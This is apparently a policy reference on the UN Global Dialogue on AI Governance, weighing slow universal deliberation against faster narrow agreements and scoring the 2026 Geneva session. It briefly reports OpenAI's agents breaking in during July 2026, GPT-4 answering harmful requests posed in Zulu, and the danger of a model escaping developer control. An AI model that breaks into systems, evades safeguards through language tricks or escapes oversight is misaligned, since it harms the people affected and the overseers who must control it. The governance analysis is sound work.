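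In 2019 a UN panel on digital cooperation, led by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, reported complaints that the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) produced no outcomes anyone could act on and attracted too few senior people from government and business. The dispute over who should control internet names and addresses was settled outside the IGF, when the US government gave up its oversight role in 2016. Leaks about American surveillance had increased the pressure on it to do so, and the organisation that manages the system had worked out a plan. A decade of discussion at the IGF may have made the change easier to accept, but nobody has shown by how much.

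The General Assembly renewed the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015, then made it permanent in December 2025, at the end of a twenty-year review of the UN's internet summits. Governments evidently consider it worth keeping, though that is an easy choice because it costs them little and requires nothing of them. With no texts to compare, the best available test is to ask participants to name a decision that a meeting changed, and then check whether the people who made that decision agree.

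Of these bodies, the IGF is the most similar to the Global Dialogue. Both are yearly UN meetings that are open to non-governmental participants and cannot negotiate or enforce agreements. They differ in several ways, some of which favour the Dialogue. Unlike the IGF, the Dialogue has a scientific panel, and its next co-chairs must hold consultations on common understandings. Governments also have more control over the Dialogue. Two ambassadors choose its main topics, whereas an advisory group from government, business, civil society and the technical community plans the IGF's programme.

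The most important difference is that the internet already had rules that worked without the IGF. Other organisations assigned addresses and wrote technical standards, and a network that ignored those standards could not connect to the rest, so the IGF could safely decide nothing. An AI developer that skips a safety test is not cut off in this way and may reach the market sooner. No global body sets rules for advanced AI that would stay in force while the Dialogue continued its discussions. Twenty years of discussion without decisions would therefore be a much worse result for AI than it was for the internet.

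### How long each body took

The table shows the number of years from the meeting at which governments founded each body or began talks to the year when the first binding rule on the activity itself took effect. The choice of starting point makes a large difference. Ozone took four years from the Vienna conference but 15 from the first scientific paper on CFCs. Whether a body decides by vote or by consensus matters less than it might seem. The bodies on aviation and ozone were the quickest and can update technical rules by vote, but each founding treaty bound only the states that chose to join it. Climate negotiators reached binding limits by consensus, and WHO's members still have no pandemic agreement in force although their rules allow them to vote.

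| Body or talks | Start | First binding rule in force | Years | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1944 | Chicago Convention, 1947 | 3 | Two-thirds vote of the council on standards, unless most members object |
| Ozone | 1985 | Limits on CFCs, 1989 | 4 | Consensus if possible, otherwise a large majority for adjustments |
| Nuclear energy | 1956 | Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | 14 | Votes within the IAEA; the treaty binds only states that join |
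| Climate | 1988 | Kyoto emission limits, 2005 | 17 | Consensus |
| Pandemics | 2021 | None yet under the Pandemic Agreement | 5 so far | Two-thirds vote possible; negotiators seek consensus |
| Autonomous weapons | 2014 | None | 12 so far | Consensus |
| Internet Governance Forum | 2006 | None, and no power to make one | 20 so far | No negotiated decisions |

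## Weighing deliberation against fast collective action

Climate negotiators needed 17 years to bring a binding limit into force, and 12 years of talks on autonomous weapons have not produced one. Waiting that long is worthwhile only if the eventual agreement is much better than one governments could have reached sooner. UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026) reports that Guterres opened the Geneva session in July 2026 by warning that AI was moving faster than the world's institutions could respond. He described it as an experiment on whole societies "without a plan, and without consent". A few capable governments might write a plan within months, but getting 193 states to consent takes much longer.

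### The case for deliberation

Most governments have no seat in the smaller forums, yet Global Partners Digital points out that people in the global South are among the most exposed to harm from AI. *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) summarizes a February 2026 meeting of diplomats, companies and campaigners, where speakers called the UN the only forum in which all countries have an equal seat. On this view, a rule that a few powers impose on everyone else is unfair even if it makes everyone safer.

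People may also be more willing to keep a rule they helped to choose. The economists Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman tested this in 2010 with a game in which each player gains by cheating but everyone does better if nobody cheats. Players voted on whether to fine cheats, and a computer then randomly either followed the vote or made the choice itself. Under the same fine, players cooperated more when their vote had introduced it than when the computer had. These were students in a laboratory, so the result may not apply to states. The players also voted on an actual rule, which members of the Global Dialogue do not do.

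Wide participation also brings in information. AI systems trained in rich countries can perform poorly elsewhere, as speakers at the February meeting noted. In 2023, researchers at Brown University found that GPT-4 often answered harmful requests written in Zulu and other less common languages, though it refused the same requests in English. A small group of English-speaking officials could easily approve a safety test that misses this weakness.

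Finally, a narrow agreement leaves gaps. If six countries restrict a dangerous kind of model, a developer can move to a seventh. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) argue that AI's risks cross borders, so rules in one country or region cannot contain them, and they want a framework centred on the UN. Their report comes from the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, and fits China's preference for UN-led governance, but the validity of the argument does not depend on its source.

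All of these benefits require governments to listen to the groups they invite, because a group that attends without influencing anything has little reason to feel bound by the result. After Geneva, campaigners complained that governments and other participants had few chances to engage directly, according to Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*.

### The case for speed

The British scholar David Collingridge described the basic difficulty in 1980. When a technology is new, governments could control it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and control is slow and expensive. Deliberation helps governments learn about the harm, but the time it takes makes control harder.

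Some options disappear. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and Belfield's plan to monitor data centres works only while dangerous models need large ones. Political opposition can grow too. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the British think tank Chatham House, cites estimates that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. It also reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50% in four years. Companies that have spent such sums will resist a limit more strongly than they would have before.

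According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the central tension of any universal process is that inclusiveness makes it legitimate but also makes agreement on substance harder. Aneja and Gupta write that the Scientific Panel, in its preliminary report, and participants in the Geneva discussions both acknowledged a growing gap between what AI can do and how well anyone can manage the risks. If that gap grows between sessions, delegates will start each session further behind.

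Supporters of speed can also appeal to consent. People in countries without AI companies have not agreed to risk a catastrophe while diplomats talk. An early agreement among the states that create the risk might serve those people better than taking part in a meeting that changes nothing.

### What ten months of delay costs

METR tracks AI progress by the length of software task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it doubles about 2.8 times (10 ÷ 3.6) in the ten months between the Geneva and New York sessions, a nearly sevenfold increase. If the best model could do an eight-hour task when delegates left Geneva, the best model when they meet in New York could do one of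 about 55 hours.

A sevenfold increase in task length means that officials who write a rule for the models they know in July may be regulating quite different ones by May. It does not mean that catastrophe has become seven times as likely, because task length does not measure danger. Rewriting an accounting program might take a person weeks and threaten nobody, while a short answer about a pathogen could help to kill thousands.

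The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. With an error of that size, the ten-month increase would be between about 5.8 and 8.5 times. The task lengths are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

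Equal multiples of task length are also not always equally hard for AI to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But the easier range, about 2 to 30 minutes, is far below what the best models can now do, so this finding affects comparisons with the past more than the estimate for the coming months.

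Two other criticisms concern what the tasks represent. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design evaluations and found none of them useful, so progress on work that needs judgement is slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's results with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These are good reasons not to treat a 55-hour task as a week of any employee's work. They are less reassuring about hacking, because a program can easily check whether an attack has succeeded, as it can check the results of many of METR's tasks.

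Delay may also be getting more harmful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast at Anthropic as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Governments that want to deliberate about the pace of AI therefore lack this evidence.

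### A narrow agreement now or a broad one later

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose AI carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each month, which adds up to about 6% over five years if governments do nothing. They can choose one of two agreements:

- A narrow agreement among a few capable states starts immediately. It covers the developers responsible for 80% of the risk (its *coverage*) and halves the risk from them (its *depth*), so the total falls by 40%.
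- A broad agreement starts in two years. It covers 95% of the risk and also halves it, so the total falls by 47.5%.

Under the narrow agreement, the monthly risk is 0.06% for 60 months, or 3.6% in all. Under the broad one, it is 0.1% for 24 months and 0.0525% for the other 36, or 4.3% in all. The narrow agreement is the better choice, even though it would protect people slightly less each month after the second year. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

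| Assumption (all invented) | Risk with narrow agreement now | Risk with broad agreement in two years | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.6% | 4.3% | Narrow |
| A major AI power stays out of the narrow agreement, so it covers only 50% | 4.5% | 4.3% | Broad |
| The broad agreement is deeper and cuts the risk it covers by 80% | 3.6% | 3.3% | Broad |
| It is that deep, but there is an even chance that the talks fail | 3.6% | 4.6% | Narrow |
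| The broad agreement is shallow and cuts the risk it covers by 20% | 3.6% | 5.3% | Narrow |
| Monthly risk is 0.05% for two years, then 0.25% | 6.1% | 5.9% | Broad |
| Monthly risk is 0.25% for two years, then 0.05% | 4.7% | 6.9% | Narrow |

The broad agreement is in force for 36 months instead of 60, so if the risk is constant, it must cut that risk by 67% instead of 40% to break even (40% × 60 ÷ 36). Wider coverage alone cannot achieve this, because the narrow agreement already covers most of the risk. The extra two years of talks must also produce a deeper agreement.

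The level of monthly risk affects how much is at stake but not which agreement is better, because doubling the risk in every month would roughly double both totals. The timing of the risk does matter. If most of the danger comes after the second year, the stronger agreement will be in force when governments need it most, so rising danger can be a reason to wait, although people usually cite it as a reason to hurry. Acting quickly makes most sense when most of the danger falls within the next two years.

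Research by Hoffman's team suggests that treaties negotiated by more countries tend to have weaker effects, and most of the talks on other subjects took longer than two years. Both points favour the narrow agreement. However, it needs the United States and China, and neither has agreed to limit its most advanced models. A group of willing governments without frontier developers might cover 10% of the risk, and then they would lose very little by waiting for a broader agreement.

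### Designs that combine speed and participation

The example makes governments choose between the two agreements, but they could sign the narrow one now and replace it with the broad one in two years. The risk would then fall to 3.3%, lower than with either agreement alone. The G20 is one place to start, since it includes India, Brazil and South Africa as well as the main AI powers. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can use its G20 presidency to seek safeguards against loss of control, but only with the support of the United States and China.

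Starting small can make the second stage harder, because latecomers have to accept rules they did not write. Wilkinson and colleagues note that rich economies dominated the reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, and that poorer countries hurt by the crisis had little influence. The founders could reduce this problem by publishing the conditions for joining and setting a date on which new members can reopen the text. If they do neither, other governments may reasonably conclude that the universal stage will never come.

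#### Majority votes

Majority voting would stop one or two governments from blocking or weakening a text that nearly everyone supports, but outvoting a state does not make it comply. If 191 countries voted to limit frontier models and the United States and China voted against, the American and Chinese companies that build most of these models could continue as before.

One option is to require support from the states that matter most as well as a majority of all states. Under the original Montreal Protocol, an adjustment needed the votes of two thirds of the parties voting, representing at least half of all parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. An AI agreement could count computing power instead. But the United States hosts most of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so requiring half of that capacity would give it a veto. A lower threshold would let other states outvote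 the United States, which would then have little reason to join.

#### A short treaty with technical annexes

Governments could agree on lasting duties, such as testing dangerous models before release, and leave the thresholds and test methods to annexes that experts update quickly. Aviation and ozone rules work roughly this way. AI rules would need frequent updates. At the rate METR currently reports, the length of task that models can do grows about tenfold in a year but less than twofold in three months, so quarterly updates would keep far closer to the technology than annual ones.

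Diplomats may call a political dispute technical to postpone it, much as WHO's members did with the annex to the Pandemic Agreement. Fast updates also favour governments and companies with many specialists. A small country that can send one diplomat to a yearly meeting may not be able to follow four revisions a year, so the annexes would probably need to come with a fund for technical advice.

#### Emergency procedures

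A forum can deliberate slowly in normal times if officials have agreed in advance what to do in an emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest draft agreements made of separate parts, so that governments can use the parts that fit a particular crisis. They also want direct lines between governments, teams of experts from national AI safety institutes, and emergency powers that start automatically when stated conditions are met. Their precedent is the Montreal Protocol's 2016 amendment on HFCs, which existed as a full draft years before enough governments were ready to accept it.

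These preparations cost little compared with a standing regulator, and some need no treaty. The UN's digital office, for example, could write a procedure for incidents that cross borders. But governments have to agree beforehand on what the draft covers and what counts as an emergency. An automatic trigger can also give officials excessive powers after a false alarm, so the Chatham House study recommends that courts and public scrutiny limit those powers. The most serious weakness is that emergency procedures start after something has gone wrong. They could help contain a cyberattack, but might come too late for a system that humans can no longer shut down.

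#### Separate tracks

A forum could also discuss most subjects at the usual pace and move critical risks to a faster group. Officials can define open-source AI in regular sessions, but they should not wait for that definition before agreeing on a test for models that help people make biological weapons. The Scientific Panel now publishes thematic briefs between the yearly sessions, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). A brief about a new danger could prompt the faster group to meet within weeks.

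Governments would probably argue about which risks belong in that group. Poorer countries could also be left discussing training courses while the great powers made the important decisions separately. Drawing members from every region and requiring them to report to the full Dialogue would help, though it would also slow the work somewhat. Neither track could deal with military AI, which lies outside the Dialogue's mandate.

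#### Slowing the technology

These designs all try to make governments faster, but slowing AI would have a similar effect. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called on developers to "pace the frontier" so that safety work and independent oversight can catch up. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis have backed the idea without working out the details. If the doubling time rose from 3.6 to 7.2 months, task length would grow about 2.6 times between two sessions ten months apart, instead of nearly seven. But verifying that every company had slowed would itself require an agreement.

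### Whether progress needs a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better meetings will be enough, because the United States and China put national advantage first, other countries want access to AI more than limits on it, and companies know far more than regulators. They argue that rapid progress may become possible only when a disaster makes the consequences of inaction too serious to accept.

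Its three main cases had very different results. The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit all the major economies at once. Specialists understood how it spread, and central banks already had the power to act. Governments created the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but few international rules followed because no institution had the authority or a plan. COVID-19 killed at least seven million people, yet governments argued over its origin, hoarded vaccines and built little that would help with the next global threat.

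Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to good rules if it harms all the major powers, has a clear cause, and falls in a field that already has trusted experts and working institutions. Their three cases show that a large death toll is not enough to produce good rules, but they cannot show how often crises that meet these conditions do so, particularly since the researchers chose the cases for their differences.

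The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, four months after the study came out, met few of these conditions. It mainly harmed one company, and no international body had authority to respond. As the study would predict, it led to a Security Council meeting but no international rule. Two days after that meeting, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents. The channel resembles the direct lines the study recommends, although nobody has shown that the break-in led to it.

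Waiting for a crisis would be reckless, because the first serious one might be impossible to contain. The study acknowledges that acting in advance would be better and calls its own approach "explicitly second-best". It recommends preparing for a crisis, and much of that preparation is discussion. It describes large UN meetings as too slow for an emergency but able to produce common language and red lines that officials use when one occurs. It also suggests the Global Dialogue as a place for the informal talks that have to precede a draft.

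### Dialogue as a form of governance

Some international lawyers treat discussion itself as part of governance. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, describes the Global Dialogue as a space where governments can compare and contest their different rules and, where appropriate, make them work together. Such discussion can change practice without a treaty. If a Kenyan official learns in Geneva how South Korea defines a serious AI incident and copies the definition, companies in both countries can file the same report.

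The article is less optimistic about what delegates have in common. It expects a dialogue to rest on some shared understanding of the problem, but found that governments were divided even on whether to mention human rights. Statements in Geneva also included very little about where governments could deal with AI's risks to peace and security. The most promising theme was wider access to the technology. Discussion therefore seems most useful as a form of governance when states already want similar things and need to learn how to get them. It does less when one government's safety depends on another giving up an advantage, as is usually the case with frontier AI.

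The crisis argument and the case for dialogue are partly compatible. Both support meetings that leave officials with shared definitions, contacts and draft texts. They give little support to a forum where ministers only read out prepared statements, since that doesn't prepare anyone for a crisis or change anyone's rules before one happens.

### What each session should show

Participants at the February 2026 meeting did not expect the Global Dialogue to provide final answers immediately, but they linked its credibility to concrete outcomes, "even if incremental". The example of the two agreements suggests that more time is justified only if deliberation makes the eventual agreement broader, deeper or more likely, and if the world has some protection in the meantime.

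A forum that deliberates on a critical risk has therefore earned the time until its next session if it can show the following in public documents:

1. **Protection in the meantime.** At least one named government or company has put a measure in place that reduces the risk now, or has promised to do so by a date before the next session. Examples include an incident hotline or provisional limits on a dangerous capability.
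2. **Movement towards an agreement.** Governments have settled in writing at least one question that was open at the previous session, or a government that could defeat the agreement has accepted a point it used to reject. At a first session, it is enough for such a government to state what evidence or wording would satisfy it.

A forum must meet both conditions, because a hotline without progress in the talks leaves the underlying danger in place, and that progress protects no one until an agreement takes effect. Attendance, a new list of themes or a decision to meet again satisfies neither condition. The measure need not come from the forum itself. If a small group has already acted, the forum meets the first condition as long as it does not delay or weaken that work.

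After one failure, the chairs should publish which question is unresolved and which governments disagree about it. After two consecutive failures, governments that want limits on the critical risk should negotiate them elsewhere and keep using the forum for subjects where it is still useful. In the example, if the talks took a third year, the broad agreement would have to eliminate the risk to match the narrow one.

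## Judging the Geneva meeting of 2026 and setting the test for New York in 2027

Participants in Geneva completed the modest task that governments had given the Global Dialogue. They discussed AI for two days and heard from the Scientific Panel, and the co-chairs published a summary two months later. The meeting achieved much less when judged against the danger from advanced AI. That shortfall matters for the New York meeting, where the new co-chairs have a harder task.

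### What happened in Geneva

Published attendance figures range from 2,200 to more than 4,200. EEAS used the highest figure, but Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, gave it at the closing ceremony as the number of people who had registered, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Some of those people probably never came. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, 163 country delegations and over 60 ministers. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives the figure of 2,200 and attributes it to the co-chairs at an event just after the Dialogue. The United Nations still counts 163 countries, so that is the safest figure to use.

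The first day began with speeches and the Scientific Panel's report. Governments then made statements for two hours, and other participants joined them for a third hour. In the afternoon, sessions on AI's opportunities and on the divide between rich and poor countries ran at the same time, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Sessions on safety and human rights followed the next morning. The last afternoon included another hour and a half for governments and a "Dialogue of Dialogues" on how the many AI initiatives fit together.

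The programme therefore set aside three and a half hours for government statements. If all 163 delegations had shared that time equally, each would have had 77 seconds. The final session overran, and the Salvadoran co-chair, Egriselda López, said she hoped there would be more time in future to hear all the speakers.

Some of the thematic discussion was more detailed. In the safety session, Syed Ahmed of the technology company Infosys said that using AI to translate between different countries' rules had been harder than his company expected, because the same word can carry different requirements. Under an international technical standard, he said, "transparency" means that a company can explain its model, while under the EU's AI Act it means keeping logs and other evidence. Yoichi Iida, a Japanese government adviser, said that when officials compared the G7's voluntary framework for advanced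 AI with one from Southeast Asia, they found far more similarities than gaps. Both accounts, recorded in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, are good examples of the exchange of lessons set out in the mandate.

António Guterres opened the meeting with four priorities, which Yang (2026), in *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, lists as safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. The transcript from the United Nations shows what he wanted under each:

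- Safety: common baselines for the most advanced systems, common ways to verify risks, and a child-safety pledge. Companies would have to test any system that children can use before releasing it, and stop AI from generating sexual images of children.
- Human rights: people, not machines, should make the final decisions in courts, hospitals and policing.
- Capacity: a UN-supported training network, for which more than 20 countries had already nominated centres, and a global fund for skills, data and computing power.
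- Transparency: AI companies should publish how much carbon, water and land they use, and run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030.

The 2030 target was the only deadline among these requests, and it concerned electricity.

### What the co-chairs wrote

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September, 63 days after the meeting. In the co-chairs' summary, they observed "four areas of emerging convergence":

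1. AI could do a great deal for development if people weigh its opportunities against its risks and countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Everyone involved must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
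4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

None of the co-chairs' four areas of convergence includes catastrophic risk, loss of human control or a promise with a date. The word "safety" is also missing, although safety was the Secretary-General's first priority and had its own session. According to Brookings, governments were the only group in the consultations before the meeting that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This may explain the omissions, because the co-chairs represent governments and the four areas are closer to what governments wanted.

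The third area also shows why a summary is weak evidence of agreement. EJIL: Talk! found that Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights in their statements, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay did. Leaving a subject out of a short speech does not mean opposing it, but the summary does not show which of these governments had accepted the co-chairs' wording. The Center on International Cooperation reports that the co-chairs did acknowledge that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

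### The scorecard

The marks below are this reference's own. "The problem" means catastrophic risk from advanced AI.

| Test | Against the mandate | Against the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Met | Partly met |
| Recognition | Met, because delegates discussed safety | Not met: level 1 on the scale from 0 to 4 |
| Commitments | Not asked for | Not met |
| Follow-up | Met | Partly met |
| Early influence | Too early to judge | None shown so far |

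#### Participation

Every member state could attend and most did, so the meeting fulfilled its mandate. It did less well at involving the states that could limit advanced AI. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty, according to Brookings. Aneja and Gupta are right that the United States stayed on the edge of the process, but their word "absence" is too strong.

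A stricter judge could call participation a failure, since Dennis and colleagues thought a summit needed senior figures from both the United States and China. A more generous judge could point to the Brookings discussion, where more than one participant saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to influence AI governance. Five civil-society coalitions complained in a joint report, published by the Global Network Initiative, that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented.

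#### Recognition

Speakers raised catastrophic risk, which is enough for level 1. The Scientific Panel had warned before the meeting that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNOG Newsroom's *AI Governance*. A Romanian official called for restraint where AI's destructive potential is greatest and welcomed talks between the leading AI powers.

To reach level 2, the chairs would have to state the danger in their own name. Tammsaar came close at the closing ceremony when he said that AI's capabilities were "advancing faster than our ability to verify and govern them". A lenient judge might accept this, but the statement doesn't specify catastrophic risk and could also describe a faulty hiring tool. The mark is based on the four areas of convergence and the speeches. If the co-chairs warned of catastrophic risk in their own name elsewhere in the 18 pages, the mark should rise to 2,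 the most a summary can earn.

#### Commitments

The governments that wrote the mandate did not ask for promises, so a low mark here is a criticism of them and not of the co-chairs. Several speakers made proposals, but these do not answer all six questions for a good promise. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, wanted shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports before the 2027 session. Her plan has a date and a clear task, but she named nobody to carry it out. Guterres's child-safety pledge has clear rules, but it was a request to companies and not a promise by them.

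UN agencies presented an improved online directory of their AI work, including training and fellowships. A UNESCO official counted 623 capacity-building initiatives in it, only 87 of which involved more than one UN body. The directory existed before the meeting, and UN staff had already started work on the training network. Someone who cares mainly about access to AI could reasonably mark commitments as partly met, since this work is useful to poorer countries, but it does little about the risk of a model escaping its developer's control.

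Tammsaar himself seemed to accept that promises were missing. He repeated a challenge, made at the meeting, to arrive in 2027 with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments".

#### Follow-up and early influence

The co-chairs delivered their summary, the UN fixed the dates of the next session, and the President of the General Assembly appointed new co-chairs in October. Measured against the problem, this follow-up earns a partial mark. A harsh judge would say it is mostly another meeting, but the next co-chairs have to seek agreement between governments, a requirement the General Assembly had already set in 2025.

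It is harder to find any early influence. The assessments by Brookings, Chatham House and the Center on International Cooperation do not identify a law or company practice that changed because of Geneva. Guterres called for common baselines and verification methods in November, but he was repeating his own proposals. The incident channel between the United States and China is important, but there is no good evidence that the Dialogue contributed to it. As Young's criticism of the Oslo-Potsdam formula suggests, officials may have learned things they have not yet used. The new co-chairs could check this easily by asking each delegation in May what it has changed since July.

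The Geneva meeting also fails half of the test for whether to give a forum more time. Some protection was in place, such as California's SB 53, but no government that could defeat an agreement said what evidence or wording would satisfy it. In September, the White House opposed any new global structure for controlling AI.

### What participants and critics concluded

Most published verdicts on Geneva are mildly positive and uncertain about what comes next. At the Brookings discussion, several participants judged the Geneva meeting a partial success because the Scientific Panel had extended the UN's attention beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the talks too abstract. The discussion's rules kept speakers anonymous, so readers cannot tell which of them had helped to run the Geneva meeting.

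The two leaders of the safety session are easier to identify. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, called Geneva "an important first step" that had provided a roadmap. (Rebecca Finlay heads Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that works with companies and campaigners.) They were judging their own session, so their praise deserves little weight, but their demands go well beyond the summary. They want developers to release a new system only after independent testers have checked it against agreed thresholds. They also asked the UN for three steps it could start immediately:

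- a formal channel from the Scientific Panel to the Dialogue before May
- a common safety baseline, built from existing texts such as the companies' Seoul commitments
- a trust fund so that poorer governments and researchers can attend

The baseline seems the most valuable of these, because governments could compare their laws with it even if they never signed a treaty. But copying the Seoul commitments would also copy their main weakness, which is that each company sets its own thresholds.

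Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) expects less of the Dialogue, arguing that it cannot restrain the United States or China but can help other countries link their rules and pool computing power. It supports Costa Rica's plan as a set of technical steps that governments can take even when relations between the great powers are bad. This lower expectation is probably realistic, and Infosys's experience suggests that even shared terminology will take considerable work. But if the Dialogue achieved only what the paper expects, the two countries where most frontier models are built would face no new limits.

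Aneja and Gupta object that the participants talked about harms without saying who causes them. Researchers have already documented many of these harms, so Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to separate questions that need more discussion from those that are ready for rules. That would be a good way to organise the New York session, though governments might disagree about which questions are ready.

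The five civil-society coalitions wanted the co-chairs to recommend prohibitions on uses such as mass surveillance, social scoring, and AI that meaningfully increases the threat from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The last example is surprising because two of the five, the Global Digital Rights Coalition and the Global South Alliance, had asked the Dialogue before Geneva to move beyond a narrow focus on AI safety. They apparently objected to how people framed the subject, not to every rule against catastrophic harm. A red line on AI-aided weapons may therefore be easier to agree on in New York than the argument about "hypothetical" risks suggests.

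The Center on International Cooperation considers that the first cycle succeeded in setting up a universal process and testing its format. It sees the main difficulty as getting agreement on more than the minimum that all participants can accept. The four areas of convergence contain nothing as specific as the framework for testing frontier models that Camelli and de Mooij had proposed, so most of the work of going beyond that minimum remains for the second Dialogue.

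### What the new co-chairs have to do

The co-chairs of the session on 3 and 4 May 2027, Mutryce Agatha Williams and Jihoon Cha, must hold consultations between governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, which was not required for the Geneva meeting. If governments agree on a text, it could reach level 3 or 4 on the recognition scale.

Williams and Cha have little time. They had 199 days between their appointment and the opening of the session. Tammsaar said that his and López's teams had worked for 249 days, and those teams did not have to broker an agreement.

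Several other processes will affect the result:

| Date | Event | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Guterres's term ends | A new Secretary-General may have other priorities |
| 3–4 May 2027 | Global Dialogue in New York | Co-chairs should have common understandings to present |
| September 2027 | High-level review of the Global Digital Compact | Governments use the common understandings and may decide whether the Dialogue continues |
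| 23 November 2027 | One year after Guterres's call | His target for a framework on AI risk |
| During 2027 | British presidency of the G20 | Britain seeks agreement on the Manchester Compact |

Brookings puts the review of the Compact in May, alongside the New York session, but the Center on International Cooperation puts it in September, which fits the General Assembly's calendar better. The review makes New York more important than an ordinary yearly meeting. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, while the Scientific Panel's members serve for three years.

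#### Guterres's one-year call

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

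The next day Guterres told the Security Council that governments should use the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel for this work, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. The call has a date and a task, but it is addressed to "member states" in general, and no government has to answer for missing the date. Guterres will also have left office by then.

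The Barbados meeting was divided in the same way as the Geneva meeting. Participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. In its official Call to Action, as Xinhua describes it, the summit asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South.

#### The Manchester Compact

Britain has announced its plan for a compact but has not secured other governments' agreement. The British prime minister's office said in November that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 is small enough to move faster than the UN, but most UN members have no seat of their own in it.

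The two efforts could help each other. If G20 leaders agree first on what counts as loss of control, the Dialogue can offer their definition to other countries. If the New York session comes first, Britain can borrow its wording. But governments in each forum could also wait for the other to act, or present the same promise twice. An assessor should credit a promise only to the forum where a government first made it.

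### A three-level test for New York

The following test is this reference's proposal, set in December 2026. To reach a level, the session must meet all of that level's conditions and those of every level below it.

| | Minimum | Adequate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed text, by 4 May 2027 | Governments publish no more than four priority areas, including the safety of advanced AI | They name loss of human control or AI-aided biological weapons as a danger, and the United States and China both accept the text | They also agree on a trigger for action and on what each state will do |
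| Promises, by 4 May 2027 | At least five named governments or companies each promise a new action by 30 September | At least two frontier developers and one government that hosts such companies make promises about the named danger | The United States and China each promise to report loss-of-control incidents to other states from 1 January 2028 |
| Help for poorer countries | By 30 June, the UN publishes who has offered money, training or computing power, and how much | Donors make their first payments by 23 November | Some of the money pays for AI testing centres in at least ten developing countries by the end of 2028 |
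| Checking | By 30 June, the co-chairs publish a summary and a list of all promises | By 15 October, an outside body reports which September promises were kept | The parties let that body examine test results and incident records |
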